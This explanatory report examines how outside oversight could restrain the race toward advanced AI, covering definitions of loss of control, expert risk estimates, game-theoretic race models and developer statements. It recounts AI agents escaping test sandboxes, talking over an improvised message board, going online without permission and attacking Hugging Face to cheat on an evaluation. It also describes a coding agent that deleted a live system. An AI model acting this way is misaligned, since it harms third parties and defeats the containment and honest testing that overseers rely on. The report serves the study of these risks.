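# How outside oversight could restrain the race to build advanced AI and lower the risk of losing control of it

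## What losing control of AI means, and what an outside check has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying, and each wants to be first. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google and Meta train rival models, as do Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer. Some of the people who build these systems, and some who study them from outside, fear that humans could lose control of a future model and that the race leaves too little time to prevent it. Developers know the most about their own models and also gain the most from continuing to build them, so it matters a good deal whether anyone outside can check them.

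That definition of AGI is demanding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses it in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, requires only that AI can do most cognitive work as well as humans. People who give very different dates for AGI are sometimes just using different definitions.

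Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions, and they cannot fully predict what it will do afterwards. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or breaks limits in ways its developer did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, the developer may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people judging them without getting more answers right. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

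Most misalignment is a minor problem that people fix, but loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues argue that this requires a system to have abilities that could undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk slightly differently, into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and breaks these into 13 measurable aspects. On either account, testing what a model can do measures only part of the risk. For example, the same model is more dangerous with broad access to a cloud-computing system than behind a customer-service chat window.

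An AI system may actively undermine human control, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. People may also cede control passively, by relying on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws partly on 14 expert interviews, concludes that oversight weakens as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) prove useful. Operators read the outputs less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. Passive loss of control will be harder for an outsider to detect, because there may be no incident to report.

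### Degrees of loss

Losing control of AI could have many outcomes between a botched job and the end of humanity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

The mildest grade is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. In an example from December 2025, recounted by Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, tried to fix a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding the live system, and the service went down for 13 hours.

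A bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps great sacrifice. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss-of-control incident when they wrote in June 2026, so this example is hypothetical. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months. If agents did seize it, and engineers could regain control by shutting down and rebuilding much of the network, the loss would be bounded.

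Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The standard example is human extinction. It is not obvious how to classify an outcome that is permanent but kills nobody. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats such outcomes as possible, up to the complete and lasting marginalisation of humanity. Stix and colleagues do not claim their boundaries are exact.

The grades matter because lawmakers have not settled on one. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts a system as out of control when it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that could include the Amazon outage. Bengio and Clare's safety report reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude the outage. A duty to report "loss of control" could therefore lead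 to many reports of minor mishaps or almost no reports, depending on which definition a legislature picks.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that people who write at length about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they accept that loss of control in this sense has been possible for a long time. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply or something else they depend on. The criticism is fair, but the definition is so broad that it includes a great many ordinary failures. The narrower definition, about AI systems that nobody can rein in, at least identifies something an outsider could try to prevent.

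### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree widely about the odds of losing control of AI, and their nearest thing to a consensus rests on evidence from 2025. In their safety report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Agents at the time could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but lost track of longer ones. Only in a laboratory had a model copied itself to new servers. The Singapore statement, from a meeting in May 2026, repeated the judgement and cited the safety report for it. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had acted on their own. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where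 developers share models. The earlier consensus predates these incidents, so it is a poor guide to how much they change the odds.

The most systematic estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which polled 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. In each round, the experts saw their colleagues' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. On average, they gave AI misalignment a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, and eight percentage points more if they did not. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The experts disagreed sharply about how much weight to give the worst outcomes. Their estimates may also be skewed upward, because some of the experts volunteered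 and specialists often give extreme events higher odds than proven forecasters do.

Individual insiders give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several for the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), former insiders told the New York City Council in October 2026 that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that dozens of current and former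 government officials see at least a 10% chance of losing control.

A much larger survey suggests otherwise. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?". The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". Yet more than half of the researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

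These findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone can consider disinformation the most pressing problem, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and want a slowdown for both reasons. The surveys cannot establish the probability, because nobody has a record of past cases to calibrate against, but the case for outside checks does not need a precise figure. Saeri and colleagues point out that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and several of the estimates above are at or above that level.

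### Danger before release

Developers could lose control of a model before releasing it. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, for research or other work, before or without releasing it. Such a model may write the company's software, run its experiments and help build its successor, which requires access that no customer's chatbot has. Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore statement that developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so staff may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A rule that first applies on the day of release doesn't cover these earlier uses. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it.

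### Kokotajlo's argument

His essay builds on that gap. Kokotajlo first forecasts a good chance that some company will train AGI before the decade ends. He then predicts that the company will by default keep the system to itself for some months, and that its leaders will try to extend that time while they use the system to automate their own research. They will fear a public backlash, rivals who speed up, and a government that might shut them down. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared for their funding, though they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He concedes that the second forecast fails if AGI turns out to be hard to train unnoticed, for instance because it has to learn from millions of customers.

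He then predicts that few people will be involved. Perhaps a few dozen will work on aligning the system and checking whether it is aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials will read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. They will bring in few outside experts, because each extra person could leak information.

The people who decide whether an AGI is aligned have motives to conclude that it is, and we can assess those motives before AGI exists. They approved the methods that trained it, so finding it misaligned would mean that they had been taking a huge risk. Retraining it might take months and a lot of money and leave them with a weaker system. The evidence may also be misleadingly reassuring, because a misaligned system might behave well only during testing.

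The ending, in which the group trusts a misaligned system, is again a forecast. Kokotajlo separates failures that people can notice and repair from failures in which the system acts to stop them noticing. Once AI systems are broadly more capable than people and have many kinds of permissions and access, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thinks this is the most likely outcome if the earlier steps hold, though he says he is not confident. His essay also gives rough percentages for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95 and two of the categories are undefined, so they are best left aside.

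The chain holds only if all its forecasts are right, and the last looks the most doubtful. If alignment turns out to be easy, biased judges will mostly be right by luck. Secrecy has not been complete either, since the companies themselves disclosed the July incidents. But the claim about motives holds even if the dates are wrong, because it applies to any powerful model that a company uses internally and assesses by itself. Saeri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They find that, without outside constraints, the developers whom experts hold most responsible for AI's risks have structural reasons not to act on that responsibility.

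### What an outside check needs

Kokotajlo proposes disclosure as a remedy but concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. An external check has to go further. It is a person or body outside a developer's management that can learn what the developer is doing, judge it and make the developer change course. Chin and colleagues similarly describe any working control loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention.

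The check therefore needs information about internal models as well as products on sale. Some of that information may not exist yet. Gioino reported that at the New York hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is. If developers have not measured the risk, an outsider may have to run the tests.

The people doing the check also need enough competence and independence to judge what they learn. Without the competence, they have to take the developer's word for what a test result means. Capable reviewers who aren't independent have reasons to prefer one answer, which is the problem in Kokotajlo's small room.

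Finally, an outside check needs the power to act, by blocking a release, halting a training run, restricting what a model may do inside the company, or making the developer pay enough that it chooses to stop. For a model deployed internally, that power has to take effect early, when people outside the company would not normally know the model exists.

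## Why competition pushes developers to take more risk

The company that builds AGI first can expect to keep most of the gain, but everyone would suffer the damage if its system escaped human control. If a developer spends three more months testing a model, it bears all the losses from the delay, including the risk that a rival overtakes it. Most of the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes to people outside the company. Even managers who care about safety will therefore tend to test less than the public would want, and less still when a competitor is close behind.

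Companies in other industries, such as drug makers, also profit from reaching the market early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that regulators, courts and customers keep drug companies from drastically cutting safety by making it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, few laws dealt with AI when the paper was written, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

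Experts polled by Saeri and colleagues gave competition between developers or states the joint highest average severity of 24 AI risks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this incentive. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

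Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is the probability that its hurried AI works. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

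s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't let the follower overtake it, which is s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but omit most of these steps.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were much safer, the follower could overtake it. For example, if the leader chose s = 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of success instead of nothing. With D = 0.5 and e = 0.5, D/e is 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. Halving enmity to e = 0.5 while keeping the lead at D = 0.2 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

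Each team in this model knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and takes it because the alternative is to let a rival win. Biased judgment, which Kokotajlo worries about, would add to the danger. If the people assessing a system underestimate its risk, the true chance of disaster will be higher than the one they thought they were accepting.

### How knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less about each other. They assumed that capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum µ with equal probability. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

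| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in, and reducing safety would often gain it nothing because it is already far ahead or hopelessly behind. A team that knows its own capability is low will take more risk. When all the capabilities are public, even a very capable leader will do so if another team is close behind.

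More knowledge generally makes things worse, except in the bottom row, where full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if µ and e are both low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when knowledge is private and µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

In this model, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, which complicates the case for asking developers to disclose more. Askell and colleagues argue that openness about intentions and conduct can have the opposite effect, because a company that can see its rivals taking care has less reason to fear that they will exploit its own caution. An inspector could also learn how capable an AI system is without telling the company's competitors. We can't tell from a theoretical model with invented units whether public disclosure has made real developers hurry.

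### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether developers could cooperate depends on which game they are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. The upper half of this table uses the paper's payoffs, and the lower half swaps the 3 and the 4.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival races |
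|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: developer races | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: developer races | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whether its rival races or is careful. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because a developer gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will be careful.

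The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer wants to be careful if its rival is careful and to race if its rival races. Suppose it believes with probability t that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 4t on average and racing is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), so being careful is better when t is above two-thirds. A credible promise or an inspection can therefore change what developers do, even if their payoffs stay the same.

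Askell and colleagues use the general form of this comparison to list what makes cooperation easier. It helps if developers expect each other to cooperate, gain more when everyone is careful, lose less when they alone are careful, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more in a race that everyone joins. They note that the stag hunt is easier to fix, since any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

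Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cuts corners can expect its rivals to retaliate later. That can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progresses very quickly, the contest may be closer to a single round, with no later chance to retaliate. An AI system that speeds up research on its successor would make this worse.

### Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race

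In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe can deter everyone from racing, because mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that their result applies to players who have not yet begun to race, and argues that fear no longer deters players once a race is under way.

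In a simplified example, whoever deploys AGI first gains 10 if it works, and the other side gains nothing. There is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100, no matter who deploys. Going first is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, and letting the rival go first is worth −30. Both are losses, but going first is better by 7. If each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the figures become −293 and −300, which are still 7 apart. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whoever deploys, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

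This depends on the assumption that holding back leaves the risk unchanged. If the rival slowed down once nobody was chasing it, and the risk fell from 30% to 20%, letting it go first would be worth −20, which is better than going first. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, holding back is better only if it cuts the risk by more than 7 percentage points, but if the loss is 1,000, a cut of just over 0.7 points is enough. So a developer that fears catastrophe has a selfish reason to hold back only if it thinks doing so will make the outcome safer.

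*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well try to win.

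In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. If one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some executives ask for AI regulation while spending billions on AI, because a rule that binds every firm would relieve them of pressure that none can escape alone. They may instead only want good publicity, and we can't tell from the model which explanation is right.

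### Experiments with people and with AI models

The argument so far is deductive, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants recruited online were paired and told to act as companies developing a technology. The analysis covered the choices of 338 people. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

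Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

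The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so it earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Real developers may similarly believe that one small shortcut will decide who comes first.

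When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players copied each other. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead also took fewer risks, and those who were behind took more. That finding gave the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weak because it is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

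The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the risk-taking. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas losing control of advanced AI would affect everyone. The copying is the most useful result for AI because it suggests that one developer's shortcut could spread to others that would have preferred to be careful.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI models. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models from Google between 73% and 83%. Each model mostly kept to a few patterns of play, while people used the full range. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five AI players, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how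 often the models played Unsafe. This result doesn't support the prediction that more firms mean more danger, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

These results are weak evidence of how companies will behave, and perhaps of how the models behave too. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model from Alibaba understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. They did not report the same test for the larger models.

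### How an outside check changes the choice

If competition rewards cutting corners, an outside check can remove the reward. Let g be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, p the probability that outsiders catch it, and F the penalty if they do. The developer expects to lose pF, so cutting the corner has no expected net benefit once pF ≥ g. Askell and colleagues likewise say that fines and liability lower the value of underinvesting in safety.

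Suppose a developer could release a model two months early by skipping a set of tests, and the head start is worth $200 million. If auditors have a 20% chance of noticing, the penalty has to be at least $1 billion to deter the developer. If they have a 50% chance, $400 million is enough. A fine of $10 million wouldn't work even if auditors caught the developer every time. Better detection allows a smaller penalty, but not one below the $200 million the head start is worth.

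A penalty can help even if it is too small to deter a developer in every situation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an expected penalty of pF lowers both payoffs for racing. If pF is greater than 2, being careful is best whatever the rival does. If it is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a stag hunt. At pF = 1.5, a developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Partial enforcement may therefore be enough among companies that expect each other to comply, but it will fail if they expect each other to cheat.

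The formula also shows where penalties fail. The gain g grows when a rival is close, and if executives believe that AGI will give them lasting dominance, no realistic fine will match it. A company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Tan replies that liability could still deter a developer, because the developer can't be sure that a failure would leave no court to punish it. That is true, but it is risky to rely so heavily on a developer's uncertainty about how severe a failure would be.

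When the stakes are very large, a better penalty is to take away the developer's lead. For example, a developer with a 20% chance of getting caught would gain nothing on average by breaking a rule to save two months if the penalty were a ten-month halt. This requires someone with the power to halt development. It also requires a reasonable chance of detection, and that chance may be close to zero for a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

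### Whether developers are really racing

Being first isn't always an advantage. Askell and colleagues point out that followers can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules, and they cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. AI development may also have no final winner. If a company that comes second this year can come first next year, it has less reason to take large risks now. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further and denied that a race to AGI had begun, noting that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download.

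These are good reasons to doubt the most alarming numbers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a world in which second place is nearly as good as first has a low e, and so a lower risk. But Askell and colleagues note that a contest without a finish line still rewards speed when the gap is small. The evidence from 2025 is also mostly about states, and companies can race each other even when their governments are not racing. The developers' beliefs matter most, because developers who think that coming first is worth an enormous amount will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

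### Competing to be the safest

Companies might also compete on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. A company that publishes its safety techniques lets others adopt them. If a responsible practice helps it attract better staff, other companies have a reason to copy that practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

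A race to the top could work. It lowers g in the deterrence condition, because a developer that cuts corners loses recruits and customers. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of their own company, and the pressure works only on practices that outsiders can observe. A recruit can compare two companies' published policies but can't see how carefully each one tests a model that it uses only internally. Askell and colleagues make the same point about customers, who can't pay extra for safety they can't recognise. A race to the top therefore needs outside checks so that people can see which developers are ahead on safety.

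Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and concedes that competing on safety works best as a strategy for the leading company, although a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. Amodei now wants legislation, including limits on how fast AI can advance, which implies that he doesn't think competition on safety is enough.

### Racing a rival state

The hardest objection to restraining the race is about China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, gives the usual answer to why anyone is still building this technology: if we don't, they will. Amodei rejects a pause partly on these grounds, arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The fear is that AGI would provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world, and that a dictatorship would use it to make its rule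 permanent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could even make AI safer, because if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment. The formula s = D/e seems to support this, since a larger lead allows more safety. But teams in that model start with their capabilities and give up nothing to get them. A country that builds its lead by hurrying may have given up a lot of safety before it has any lead to use.

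A government that acts on its fear of losing makes the race more dangerous for both sides, even if that fear is reasonable. In the formula, a government that thinks losing to China would be as bad as a catastrophe has e = 1, the value that produced an 80% chance of disaster in the earlier example.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could end badly for the United States in three ways: the country could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They doubt that China would do nothing while the United States gained a decisive advantage. They also doubt that the United States would use its lead to improve safety, given that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence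 could also help a would-be dictator at home.

Winning the race may also bring less advantage than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI improves gradually, a country that is slightly ahead may not be able to dominate one that is slightly behind. The follower could also catch up by stealing the leader's model, or slow the leader down by sabotaging its data centres. The leader would also have no advantage if it lost control of its AI.

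They revise the prisoner's dilemma to reflect these points. When both sides race, each gets 1 instead of 2. A side that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, the same as each side gets when both hold back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is still never worse, since it ties if the rival holds back and gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their argument also depends on the claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

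Suppose American restraint lowered the chance that China races from 80% to 40%. Holding back would then be worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the United States, and racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If the chance stayed at 80% whatever the United States did, holding back would be worth only 0.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact payoffs, but the example illustrates that the disagreement is about how much American restraint would influence China. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, and they think such certainty is unrealistic.

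So it matters whether China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues think it isn't obviously doing so. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces the claim that China is sprinting to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources, many of them in the technology industry. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. This is reasonable evidence about what China does in public but weaker evidence about what it might do in secret, and Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting an American company to hide an AGI project apply at least as well to a Chinese one.

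Even if China is racing, that is a stronger argument against a long American pause than against outside checks in general. A safety rule that binds all American developers equally doesn't make any of them fall behind another, and it shortens their lead over China only by the delay it causes. Some safety measures need not shorten the lead at all. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

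## What developers say about the risk and what they do under pressure

Critics accuse AI developers of playing down the danger of what they are building. This could mean that a company denies the risk in public, withholds what it knows, weakens an earlier safety promise, or overrules employees who object. A company can do some of these things without doing the others. For example, an executive might warn about human extinction in an interview while the company doesn't disclose a recent break-in.

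Until 2026, arguments about how developers would act under pressure rested mostly on their incentives. That year, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers, and outsiders could begin to compare what the companies said with what they knew at the time.

### What the companies say in public

Large companies say little about AI escaping human control. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company in the sample acknowledged that a race to deploy AI could come at the expense of safety, a risk that experts had ranked among the most severe. However, a company may leave a risk out of an annual report without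 denying it. The team collected most of the documents early in 2026, and the sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares did not trade publicly.

The leaders of those two companies often talk about the danger. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On November 30, Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the two companies' message as a plea for someone to stop them.

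Anthropic has also warned investors about the risk. About 80 of the 261 pages in the prospectus for its planned share sale cover risk factors, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

The companies at the centre of the race therefore can't fairly be accused of publicly denying the risk. But Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI law, complained in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He was describing the whole industry, so his remark doesn't prove anything about AI companies, but it is a reason to look at what they lobby for. A general warning about the risk also doesn't commit a company to anything or give a regulator information about what a particular model did recently.

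### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began as a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other, and left out many of the protections in its public models. The agents found ways to communicate and get online, then attacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

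Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June 27 entry comes from Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), and the July 17 entry comes from Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
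| June 27 | Another OpenAI team followed up an automated security flag and found more evidence of the activity. |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed the internal service that held the message board. OpenAI opened a security incident, later rebuilt the service and resumed testing. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. |
| July 11 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
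| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement. |

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence for six days, within limits it set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to Jackson and Ford, 95% of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had never released. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they probably had no permission to attack Hugging Face and then continued, while a few refused to take part.

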